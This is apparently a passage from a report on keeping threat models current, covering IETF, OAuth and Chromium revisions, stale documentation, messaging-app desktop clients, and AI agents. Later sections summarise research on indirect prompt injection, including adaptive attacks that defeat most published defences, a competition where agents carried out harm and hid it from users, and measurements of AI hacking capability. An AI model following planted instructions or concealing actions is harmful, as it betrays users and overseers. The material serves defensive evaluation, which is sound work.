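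For *Threat Modelling and Vulnerability Assessment for IoT Solutions* (2025), Parvanov, Tsagkidis and de Oliveira Neto interviewed eight practitioners, most of them at one Swedish consultancy that builds internet-connected devices, and checked their answers against the bug reports, design documents and code from a completed project. The developers thought about threats throughout a project but relied on experience and wrote little down. This leaves little documentation to go out of date, but it also means a new engineer can't see what the team assumed. A security expert who worked with the company said that threat modelling made teams realise how many assumptions they had simply been accepting.

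Research on systems with AI agents has so far paid more attention to creating threat models than to maintaining them. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied a small German company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports for them. Three of its ten processes used language models. The researchers applied three threat modelling methods designed for AI systems and compared the results with OWASP's list of ten major risks for applications built on language models. Seven of the company's developers then read the results and rated the methods, including how much effort each would take to use regularly.

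The study did not follow the system over time, and the developers judged methods that the researchers had applied for them. Its most relevant finding for keeping threat models current is that the methods gave limited support for finding supply chain threats, which can reach a system through the outside models and software it depends on. For the coding agent, a change in the provider's model would be one such threat. If the method doesn't prompt a team to think about its suppliers, the team may never write down what it assumes about them.

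## Revision histories: how published threat models changed

Most organisations keep their threat models private, so outsiders can't see how long a false assumption stayed in the text. Standards bodies and open-source projects often publish theirs, and readers can use the dated versions to work out which assumption failed, when people learned of it and how long it took to correct the document. Good public records exist for the general threat model of the internet, for the OAuth standard and for the Chromium web browser.

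### The internet threat model

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards that computers use to communicate online and publishes them in a numbered series called RFCs. Every RFC must discuss security, but many of these discussions were weak, so Rescorla and Korver (2003) explained how to write better ones in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*. They circulated an early draft in October 1999. The final version, RFC 3552, included a threat model that writers of other standards could adopt.

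The model assumes that an attacker has almost complete control of the network between two devices and can read every message, remove or change messages undetected, and forge messages that seem to come from a trusted machine. It also assumes that attackers have not taken over the devices themselves, which engineers call end systems. Rescorla and Korver explained this limit by noting that protection becomes extraordinarily difficult once an attacker controls an end system, although a good design can reduce the damage.

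In June 2013, newspapers began reporting on documents Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency, which described mass surveillance of internet traffic. The IETF discussed the problem at a meeting in Vancouver that November. In May 2014 it published RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), which recorded its members' consensus that standards should, where possible, make such monitoring much more expensive or infeasible. Robachevsky (2014), in *IETF Issues RFC 7258 Declaring That Pervasive Monitoring Is An Attack*, linked the decision to what the public had learned about surveillance over the previous year.

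Designers had assumed, without writing it down, that they did not need to plan for monitoring on this scale. The attacker in the 2003 model could already read everything, and Farrell and Tschofenig explained that pervasive monitoring differs in its scale and indiscriminate targeting, not in its techniques. RFC 3552 describes what an attacker can do to one conversation, but it doesn't cover somebody who collects everyone's conversations and compares them. A standard could encrypt every message, as the 2003 model would suggest, and still reveal who was contacting whom and when. Farrell and Tschofenig acknowledged that existing standards generally did not deal with this.

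The IETF left the text of RFC 3552 alone and covered the new threat, pervasive monitoring, in a separate document, RFC 7258. Under RFC 7258, designers of a new standard need a good answer if somebody asks whether pervasive monitoring is relevant to it, but they don't have to add a section on the subject. Farrell and Tschofenig also chose not to list specific protections, because they expected both attacks and protections to change. This probably helped RFC 7258 age well. In a later draft for the IETF, Farrell counted 39 RFCs that referred to it.

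The other half of the 2003 model in RFC 3552, its assumption about end systems, has proved harder to settle. In another IETF draft, Arkko and Farrell proposed additions to the RFC, pointing out that the original had put communications security first and ruled some other threats out of scope. In *What are we trying to protect* (2019), an IETF mailing list discussion, Rescorla wrote that one proposed statement of the problem seemed reasonable for computer security as a whole but not really for the IETF. His example was Spectre, an attack that reads data from a computer's memory. Lazanski was still contesting the assumption in *A User-Focused Internet Threat Model* (2023), citing the harm from malware and ransomware.

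Both sides can accept that attackers often take over people's devices, but they disagree about whether the IETF should do anything about it. Leaving these attacks out of a threat model is safe only if somebody else deals with them. A firm that leaves out attacks on its provider's machines should therefore record who is responsible for those machines.

### OAuth

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an app access to data held by another service without giving the app their password. For example, a calendar app might use it to read a user's email. An authorization server asks the user for permission and gives the app a token, which works like a temporary key. A resource server holds the data and accepts the token.

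*OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* (RFC 6819; Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt, 2013) lists its assumptions, which makes the later changes easy to follow. It assumes that attackers have unlimited resources and full access to the network between the app and the two servers, and that any two of these three parties may conspire against the third.

RFC 6819 makes more optimistic assumptions about how people would use OAuth. It covers only apps that belong to one particular deployment and whose developers know the resource server's address in advance. It excludes apps that find their servers while running, such as an email program that works with many companies' accounts. It also excludes proposed extensions for registering apps and discovering servers, because many were still under discussion. Approval of those extensions would have been a good trigger for a review.

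The replacement advice came in January 2025 as RFC 9700. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, gave four reasons for it:

- **Attackers were still exploiting known weaknesses.** RFC 6819 had described most of these threats, but developers needed more specific advice and protections that were easier to build. For example, after a user approves a request, the authorization server sends the browser back to the app's web address. Some servers accepted any address that fitted a pattern, and attackers found addresses that fitted it too. RFC 9700 requires an exact match, with one small exception.
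- **People were using OAuth where more was at stake.** Banks, health services and governments had adopted it. This can justify a review even if every assumption still holds, because a failure would do more harm. In the formula for the review interval, L has gone up.
- **Apps no longer had fixed relationships with servers.** The same app might now connect to many providers, including some it had not known about when its developers released it.
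- **Browsers had changed.** One way of using OAuth puts the token in the web address itself, after a hash sign. Its security depended on what browsers did with that part of the address when they moved to another page, and browser makers changed this. RFC 9700 now advises against the method in most cases.

The move away from fixed relationships made mix-up attacks possible. In these attacks, an app uses two authorization servers, one honest and one controlled by the attacker. The attacker tricks the app into sending the honest server's token, or a code that the app can exchange for one, to the attacker's server. RFC 6819 had allowed for a dishonest authorization server, but its three-party model included only one authorization server. The description in RFC 9700 follows a research paper from January 2016.

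The IETF's working group posted its first draft of the new advice in March 2017, 14 months after that paper. The draft, *OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Labunets, Fett and colleagues, 2024), went through 30 versions. The group reached consensus in March 2022, but it took almost 20 months to send the document for approval, and publication took another 15. According to the group's official summary, the changes had needed long discussions and sometimes new standards. Meanwhile the 2013 text stayed as it was, and the IETF's record of changes after publication lists only an administrative update and a tag for a confirmed error.

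Developers could read the new advice before 2025 because every draft was public. According to the same summary, the open banking sector was already following it in 2023. But a developer who found only RFC 6819 could have missed the drafts, and some developers would have hesitated to rely on a text that might still change.

*Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025) proposed additions to RFC 9700 on 1 December 2025, ten months after the RFC was published, to cover threats discovered since then. The proposal would also amend five older RFCs.

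### Chromium after Spectre

Chromium is the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. A browser runs code from many websites at once and has to stop one site's code from reading another site's data. Chrome displays pages in renderer processes, which are running programs with separate memory. Before 2018, pages from different sites could share a process, and the browser relied on checks in its own code to keep their data apart.

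Researchers announced Spectre in January 2018. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the discarded work affects how quickly it can fetch certain data afterwards. Code on a web page can get past the browser's own checks by provoking a wrong guess that reads forbidden data, then using a precise clock to work out what the data was.

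Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think*, dated 29 May 2018, stated that the project now had to assume that code on a web page could read everything in its process's memory. Several independent groups had already built working demonstrations. The main response was Site Isolation, which puts different sites in separate processes so that there is nothing useful to steal. It increased memory use by about 10%, and by more on many Android phones.

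The engineers also tried weaker defences. From January 2018 they changed how the browser turned a page's code into machine instructions, so that attackers would find fewer vulnerable pieces. They also removed some of the clocks or made them less precise. They doubted that either measure would last. A browser contains too much code for anyone to find every vulnerable piece, and attackers can use surprisingly imprecise clocks.

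The new threat model depends on the assumption that the processor and operating system keep processes apart. It excludes attacks that cross from one process to another because a browser can do nothing about them. Rescorla and Korver had excluded attacks on end systems for a similar reason. The engineers also did not believe that attackers could use Spectre against the graphics process, which handles data from every site, but they asked for evidence to the contrary and linked to Google's bug bounty programme, which gave outsiders a reason to report it.

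*Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, highlights the engineers' comment that Spectre could affect any software that runs code from several sources and tries to separate it within one area of memory. One research result could therefore invalidate the same assumption in many organisations' threat models at once.

Chromium's engineers partly updated the document in April 2021. They added a mention of two settings, supported since Chrome 83, that websites can use to separate their data more strictly. Other passages still describe Site Isolation as unfinished and say it will be on by default in version 67 or 68. According to Chromium's security page, it has been on by default on desktop computers since version 67.

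Most of this leftover text is harmless, but one passage gives the reason for a decision. It says nobody is working on stricter separation because the team has to release Site Isolation first. That reason no longer holds on desktop computers, and the new passage describes settings that make stricter separation possible. This part of the document is out of date even though the document's date is three years newer, and readers can't tell whether the original decision still stands.

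### How long the revisions took

| Threat model | Assumption | Event | Date of event | Date of revision | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Designers need not plan for mass monitoring (unwritten) | Snowden disclosures | June 2013 | May 2014, in a separate document | 11 months |
| Internet | Attackers do not control the end systems | No single event | None | None by January 2023 | Still open |
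| OAuth | Each app belongs to one known deployment | Paper on mix-up attacks | January 2016 | January 2025 | 9 years |
| Chromium | The browser's checks can separate sites within one process | Announcement of Spectre | January 2018 | May 2018 at the latest | Under 5 months |

The lags in the table measure how long the authors took to respond after the news became public, which may be long after the assumption failed. Mass surveillance was under way before anyone leaked documents about it, and the flaw behind Spectre was in processors for years before researchers announced it. If Chromium's old assumption was that processors do not leak data in this way, it was false from the start, but if it was that attackers did not know how to exploit the leak, it may have held until shortly before the announcement. In either case, users may have been at risk for much longer than the lag shown.

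Protection can also change before or after the text does. Chromium's engineers began changing their code in January 2018, months before the date on the document. Many apps that use OAuth will have kept their old designs after January 2025, because the new requirements can stop older systems from working together.

The gap between Chromium's and OAuth's response times has at least two plausible explanations. Chromium's engineers control both the software and the document, while the OAuth group needed agreement from many companies. Spectre was also a single dramatic event, whereas the use of OAuth changed gradually as more services adopted it. Under the theory of drift, a gradual change should get a slow response, but there are too few cases to separate the two explanations.

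These documents are also a biased sample. Each has expert readers worldwide who notice mistakes and argue about them in public, and two of the events were front-page news. The table mostly leaves out the worst cases, because a threat model that nobody revised has no revision date to list. So ordinary threat models probably stay wrong for longer. On the other hand, a small team can correct its own document in an afternoon without asking an international committee.

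### Measurements from software documentation

A larger sample exists for technical documents in general. In *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022), Tan, Wagner and Treude checked the introductory files and wiki pages of projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Their sample was the 1,000 most popular projects and all 2,279 projects belonging to Google.

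Their program collected words that looked like names from the code, such as the names of functions and variables. It then counted how often each name appeared in the code when somebody last edited the document, and how often it appeared in the latest version. If the count had fallen to zero, the program marked the reference as outdated. In one Google project, a developer renamed a setting in June 2018, but the installation guide kept using the old name until the researchers reported it.

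| Measure | Popular projects | Google projects |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with an outdated reference when analysed | 28.9% | 5.4% |
| Average time those references had been outdated | 4.7 years | 4.2 years |
| Projects with an outdated reference at some point in their history | 82.3% | 29.7% |
| Outdated references later resolved | 73.6% | 55.5% |
| Resolved references that had lasted over a month | About 55% | About 45% |

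The averages of more than four years overstate how long a typical mistake lasts, because a snapshot mostly captures long-lived ones. A mistake that lasts four years is 48 times as likely to be present on the day of the analysis as one that lasts a month. About half of the references that projects resolved were gone within a month. That share may be too high, because developers sometimes deleted large numbers of files and then restored them, which the program counted as a mistake followed by a correction.

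The program can also flag references that are still correct. Tan and colleagues reported outdated references to 15 active Google projects, after checking by hand that each project had at least one genuine case. Four projects agreed, four replied that the reference was still correct, and seven had not answered. The program also misses some mistakes, because a document can be wrong even if every name in it still exists.

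Other research suggests that outdated documentation is a common complaint. *Software Documentation Issues Unveiled* (2019) analysed 878 mailing list messages, bug reports and other items about documentation problems. Tan and colleagues cite its finding that 39% of the problems with content involved out-of-date information.

This is only indirect evidence about threat models. An assumption such as "only employees can write to this repository" contains no name that disappears when the firm gives customers write access. People who follow outdated installation instructions also tend to get stuck and complain, while nothing visibly breaks when a security assumption fails. This suggests that mistakes last longer in threat models. But a threat model is often shorter than a wiki and may have an owner whose job includes checking it. The percentages don't carry over to threat models either, since they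 differ by a factor of five between the two groups of projects. Tan and colleagues suspect that this is because Google's projects are generally much smaller.

The method may be more useful than the numbers. In *Wait, wasn't that code here before?*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2023) turned their program into a tool that checks the documentation whenever a developer proposes a code change. Some of the Dutch interviewees wanted something similar for threat models. Because many assumptions name an element of the diagram, a tool could flag them when a team removes or renames that element. It would miss changes in how an element behaves if the name stays the same, as when an upgrade lets the coding agent's package mirror accept uploads.

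Researchers could get more direct evidence by collecting every threat model they can find in public code repositories, including neglected ones, and comparing each version with the software as it was when that version was written. The sample would grow if more organisations followed Kohnfelder and Shostack's advice to publish their threat models.

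## Tests after a change: new features, new models and new suppliers

A revision history can show when authors corrected a threat model, but only a test can show whether a product's protections still work after a change. Researchers have run such tests on messaging apps that added a desktop version and, more recently, on AI agents, whose models and attackers can both change within months.

### Messaging apps on a shared computer

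End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. Messaging apps with this protection started on phones, and their designers worried mainly about eavesdroppers elsewhere on the network, including the company running the service. The companies later added desktop clients, versions of the app for laptops and other computers. Families often share a computer, and employers often manage their staff's machines remotely, so other people can reach a desktop client more easily than a phone.

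Das Chowdhury, Sameen and colleagues (2023), in *Threat Models over Space and Time*, tested how well six apps had adjusted to the addition of a desktop client. They drew two data flow diagrams for each app, one of the phone version and one with the desktop client added. The threat model for the phone version assumed a remote eavesdropper, while the one that included the desktop client assumed someone with brief access to the computer, such as a border official, an abusive partner or an employer's system administrator. The researchers then took the second attacker's role against their own test accounts to see whether brief access could become lasting access. They classified the results with STRIDE and with LINDDUN, a similar checklist for privacy threats.

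| App | Could the attacker impersonate the user? | What the attacker could learn | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Yes | Past and future messages | Little, since unlinking the computer did not reliably end the access |
| WhatsApp | Yes | Messages | Linked computers expire, and the phone warns of new ones |
| Telegram | Yes | Contacts, but not messages in existing secret chats | Optional password and automatic logout |
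| Element | No | Whom the user had spoken to, and when | Message keys stay on one device |
| Viber | No | Nothing | The phone must approve every computer |
| Wickr Me | No | Nothing | The account's keys work on one device only |

All six apps required approval on the user's phone for the first desktop client. Signal, WhatsApp and Telegram then let more clients be added without the phone, so an attacker who had used an approved computer could set up another client. The other three apps required the phone for every client.

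Das Chowdhury and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the trust boundary with the "administrative boundary", which encloses everyone who normally has some control over the device. On a phone, that is usually just the owner. On a family computer it also includes relatives, and on a work laptop it includes the employer. If the trust boundary still encloses the whole device, these people are inside it with the user's keys. The launch of a desktop client would have been an obvious event trigger for checking the old assumption that whoever held the device owned the account.

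However, the researchers inferred the companies' threat models from public documents and from how the apps behaved, so the experiment can't show what those models contained. Many messaging companies treat the security of the user's device as outside their scope, so some may have known about the threat and accepted it. They did have warnings. Signal's users had been questioning one of the relevant design decisions in public since 2017. In 2018, malware exploited the weakness in Telegram, and researchers at Cisco then found that Signal, WhatsApp and Telegram all accepted a copied client as genuine. If the companies knew about the threat, re-reading their threat models would not have helped unless somebody also reconsidered the decision to accept the risk.

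Messaging services may have had a good reason for not trying to prevent copying. Strict checks can lock people out of their own accounts when their devices fall out of sync, and an earlier study that Das Chowdhury and colleagues cite gives this as the main practical reason.

The researchers ran all the desktop tests on MacBooks with one kind of attacker, and did not try to alter messages in transit. Signal was the only app they tested for regaining access after the user had unlinked the computer, so its poor result partly reflects a harder test. The paper's text lists denial of service as a threat to Signal and Telegram, but its results table marks it as impossible. The findings describe the versions tested, and the companies may have changed their apps since.

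The researchers advise other developers to look at the difference between the old and new threat models instead of starting again. They think this need not take many resources, although they did not try it with a development team.

### Defences and attackers who adapt

A product can also lose its protection while its design stays the same, because attackers learn new methods. For AI agents, the best-studied example is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions where an agent will read them. Developers have proposed many defences, which they usually test against a fixed list of known attacks. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of those attacks that get the agent to do what the attacker wants. A firm that relies on this rate is assuming that attackers will use only the attacks on the list.

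In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences using attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences target prompt injection and others target jailbreaks, where users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Human participants in a competition with over 500 entrants also broke every defence it covered. In a smaller set of cases where both were tried, the automated attack succeeded in 69% and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

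These were deliberately strong attackers with a lot of computing power, and in some tests they could see how likely a filter rated each attempt to be an attack. A stranger who plants text in a public file would rarely have that advantage. Nasr and colleagues used each defence's own benchmark where they could, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five AI models, using a more realistic attacker that needs fewer resources. The attacker learns only how often an attack succeeds and has six rounds to improve its attack on each target. The paper found that fixed attacks often made a defence look much better than it was. PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks got through.

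Defences that restrict what the agent can do, whatever it has read, held up better. Progent, for example, checks each action against a set of permissions. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), at the company LaunchSafe, tested it independently in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. It cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better. They used one small model and one hand-written attack template, so the adaptive attack may have been weak. Ma and colleagues' stronger attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on a different model.

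| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard, with GPT-4o-mini | Filters what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| PIGuard, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Filters what the agent reads | 0.0% | 4.6% | Ma and colleagues |
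| DRIFT, with GPT-4o-mini | Restricts the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| Progent, with Qwen2.5-7B | Restricts the agent's actions | 4.2% | 2.6% | Narisetty and colleagues |

Restricting an agent can also make it less useful. With DRIFT, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.6% of ordinary tasks, down from 70.2%. Progent and ROPE, another defence that held up well, each reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also helped to design ROPE, so an independent test of ROPE would be useful.

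Nasr and colleagues relied on existing ideas for attacks, so most of these defences were probably weak against a determined attacker from the start. A threat model that cited the near-zero figures was therefore wrong when it was written. The register should record what kind of attacker each test used, as well as the test's date.

A low attack success rate may also have little to do with the defence. Fixed attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence. A firm using that model with a filter might credit the filter, then discover after changing models that the old model had been resisting most of the attacks itself.

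How staff word their requests also affects how easily an agent can be attacked. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they left open. A request to change an address to a particular street leaves nothing open, while a request to do everything on an online to-do list means the agent takes its instructions from the list. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the most open ones. As people come to trust an agent, they may well give it vaguer instructions, which would be a form of practical drift that no software log would record as a change.

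Attackers can also try more than once. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. An attacker who can publish many packages or post many comments gets many attempts, so the single-attempt figure is a poor basis for accepting the risk.

### Whether newer models resist better

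*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives firms reasons to be more careful with model upgrades, which they often treat as routine maintenance. The researchers gave 19 models the same 40 computer tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up servers, and planted instructions from a list of 56 attacks in the material the agents would read. An AI judge decided whether each attack had influenced the agent's actions, and a separate program looked for concrete evidence such as a stolen file.

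*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent did the harm and hid it from the user in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others, including Gemini 3 Pro.

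| Older model | Newer model | Measure | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | AI judge | 26.3% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Program's checks | 25.8% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | AI judge | 17.6% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | Program's checks | 15.3% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Replayed attacks | 45% | 16% |

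The first four rows come from Nguyen and colleagues and the last from Dziemian and colleagues. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5 on both measures, by about half on the judge's measure but only a quarter on the program's. The newer Flash-Lite model did much worse than the older one on both. Without any attacks, however, it completed 92.5% of its tasks on the judge's measure, compared with 67.5% for the older model, so a firm that tested only task completion would have approved the upgrade.

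The comparison probably overstates the improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. The replayed set included attacks that people had developed against the older model, whereas nobody in the competition had been able to practise on the newer one. The set was again a fixed list, and a determined attacker might narrow the gap.

Resistance to attack often varied more between companies than between more and less capable models. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a hard science exam and its resistance to attack, and the link could have been chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar exam scores, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The researchers think that a company's training methods matter more than how capable its model is. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were tested, helped write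 the paper, although participants did not know which model they were attacking.

The software around the model, which developers call the harness, also affects the result. In the coding agent, the harness is the controller program. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in their own simple harness and replayed them against the same model in two commercial ones, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 still worked. Some of this drop may be luck, because many attacks that had succeeded in Dziemian and colleagues' competition failed when the researchers repeated them against the same model. Even so, a firm shouldn't assume that a published figure for a model will apply to its own system.

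Refusals are not much use as a warning of an attack. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, no model openly refused in more than 1% of attacked runs. The judge also found that GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, often while also carrying out the planted instructions, so its user would usually have received working code whether or not the attack had succeeded.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest success rate according to the judge, 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short. Nguyen and colleagues compared the judge with human reviewers and found that it tended to miss successful attacks. The two Flash-Lite models had different numbers of runs, 706 and 599, so they may not have faced quite the same mix of attacks.

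A firm that wants to compare two versions itself needs enough runs to tell a real change from chance. If attacks succeed at rate p on the old version and q on the new one, the usual formula for the number of runs on each is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the standard 5% significance level, a firm needs about 130 runs on each version if the attack success rate rises from 12.6% to 26.3%, and about 2,300 if it rises from 1% to 2%. A small test can show that a model has become much easier to attack, but it can't confirm that a very resistant model has stayed that way. These run counts assume that every run is independent, so a firm that repeats a few tasks many times will need more.

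### Assurance after release

Test results can go out of date even if the firm keeps the same model. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that operate browsers, desktops and other software. It divides an agent's life into creation, deployment, operation and maintenance, and argues that a failure often appears in a later stage than the one that caused it. For example, an agent might send a file to the wrong place during operation because somebody gave it too many permissions at deployment.

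After an agent is released, the company behind its model may retrain it, the websites and programs the agent uses may be redesigned, and other people may update its plugins and extensions. Chen and colleagues use the term "stale assurance" for safety evidence that no longer applies after such changes. They warn that old controls can weaken faster than the team running the agent notices. For example, a filter trained to recognise attacks in one version of a web page may miss them after a redesign.

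They recommend four measures for this stage:

- **Re-evaluation gates.** The team repeats its tests before a changed version goes into use.
- **Version pinning.** The team chooses a specific version and stays on it until it decides to move.
- **Extension review.** Somebody checks the add-ons the agent can use, and what has changed in them.
- **Coordinated patching.** The team updates connected parts together, so that a fix to one doesn't break the protection of another.

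When an agent suddenly behaves differently, one suggestion is to compare versions and check recent updates to the model and its extensions before attributing the change to the agent's reasoning.

The survey reviews existing research and does not measure how quickly assurance decays. Chen and colleagues describe their framework as a way to organise the evidence, and say that real incidents may not fit neatly into one stage. The survey's recommendations sometimes conflict. Pinning a version keeps test results relevant for longer, but it leaves the firm on an old model while attackers practise against it, and it works only while the provider keeps that version running.

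### Changes at the provider

A provider can affect a firm's assumptions in several ways, and a test of the model will detect only some of them.

A silent update changes the model's behaviour but not its name. A fixed set of tests can help the firm notice such updates, though it is poor evidence of safety. If the firm runs the same tests every week and the results suddenly shift, something has probably changed, even if the tests are unlike real attacks. The firm should keep the model's settings the same each time, since they can also shift the results. For instance, turning off Kimi K2's extended reasoning raised the success rate of Dziemian and colleagues' replayed attacks from 30% to 35%.

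A provider can also retire a model. Nguyen and colleagues had tested Claude 3 Haiku under attack, but the provider withdrew it before they had run the same tasks without attacks, leaving a gap in their results that nobody can now fill. A firm should therefore run any new test on its current model straight away. Once that model is gone, the firm can't tell whether a poor result from the replacement is new.

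A new data path or subcontractor may give another company access to the firm's code without changing the model's behaviour. When Nguyen and colleagues changed only the route by which they reached a model, attack success moved by 2.5 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. This is reassuring about the model's behaviour, but it also means their attack tests would not have revealed the new route. A firm has to learn about such changes from notices, contracts and records of where its traffic goes.

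A change of owner or terms is even harder to test for, because the model, the servers and the contract may not change on the day of a sale. But the new owner might compete with the firm, answer to another country's courts or decide to stop serving some customers. New terms might allow the provider to keep code that it used to delete. Contracts and laws can require a provider to give notice, but the notice may go to the person who pays the bill instead of the person responsible for the assumption it affects.

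### Replacing the coding agent's provider

Suppose the firm with the coding agent moves to a new model provider. It keeps its repository, sandbox and package mirror, and changes only the controller program's connection. The firm still needs to check all six assumptions, though some take much more work than others.

1. **Only employees write what the agent reads.** The repository's access list hasn't changed, but the agent's reading may have. The new provider's service might include web search, or a memory that carries text from one task to the next. If the firm leaves either switched on, it has to redo the analysis of planted instructions. If both are off, it can re-read this assumption and move on.

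2. **The agent cannot reach the internet.** The firewall controls the sandbox, which is inside the firm. Some providers run tools on their own machines, where the firm's firewall has no effect. The firm should find out which of these tools are on by default, repeat the connection test, and close the route to the old provider.

3. **The mirror only serves downloads.** Changing provider doesn't affect the mirror's configuration, so a quick re-reading is usually enough. The exception is if somebody upgraded or reconfigured the mirror to install the new provider's software.

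4. **A person checks every merge.** The rule may apply to the old agent's account by name, in which case the new account might be able to merge without approval. The firm can find out by having the new agent propose a harmless change and trying to merge it without approval. The new model may also propose more changes than the old one, which would leave reviewers less time for each.

5. **The provider keeps no code.** The evidence for this was a contract with another company, so the firm has to start again. It needs to know what the new provider keeps, for how long, and which subcontractors handle it. It should also ask the old provider to confirm that it has deleted anything it still held. Until the legal team has answers, the firm can keep the agent away from its most sensitive code.

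6. **The model behaves as it did when tested.** The test results describe a model that the firm no longer uses. It has to repeat the tests in its own harness, including attacks that adapt to its defences. Ma and colleagues have released their attack software for this kind of testing.

The first and sixth assumptions need to be reviewed together, because a mistake about who writes what the agent reads may have gone unnoticed while the old model resisted planted instructions. If 20 planted instructions a year reach the agent through downloaded packages and the old model followed 1% of them, the chance of at least one success in a year was about 18%. If the new model follows 5%, the chance is about 64%. These illustrative rates show how a firm could go years without an incident and then have one soon after switching models, even though the packages had been a weak point all along.

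The firm should settle the fifth assumption before it sends the new provider any real code, so the first safety tests should use invented projects. It should finish the tests for the sixth before the new agent can propose changes to the real repository. It should check the sandbox and merge rules on the day of the switch, once the final settings are in place, and check review times again a month later.

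If the firm can, it should keep the old provider until the tests are complete, so that it can run both models on the same tasks and switch back if the new one does badly. During that period two companies may be handling its code, and the fifth assumption has to hold for both. A firm that worries about losing a provider suddenly could also test a second one in advance and keep it in reserve. It would then have to keep two sets of test results up to date, including one for a model that nobody at the firm uses day to day.

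## Capability measurements: when AI agents exceed what was assumed

A firm can test how well its own agent withstands an attack, but some assumptions in a threat model are about what attackers could do with any AI model they can obtain. Few firms could check an assumption such as "an attacker would need weeks" themselves. Some of the best public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

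### How quickly the tasks get longer

AISI gives models self-contained hacking tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Each task has an estimate of how long a human expert would take. AISI uses a model's results to calculate the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time, which AISI calls a time horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes.

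In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Two models it tested later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either estimate predicted. In May, AISI could not yet say whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

If the time horizon doubles every D months, then after m months it has grown by a factor of

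2^(m/D)

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |

The February estimate is based on few models. When AISI left out any one of them, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which would mean yearly growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures how well models do longer software tasks.

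The newest models can complete even the longest tasks in the test. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. With a doubling every 4.7 months, 16 minutes would have become about 40 minutes in that time. But the version of Mythos Preview that AISI had tested by May completed all six tasks rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. The gap is large even if Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat behind the best models of its day. Because the longest task takes 12 hours, AISI couldn't tell how much longer a task the model could complete.

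### Attacks on simulated networks

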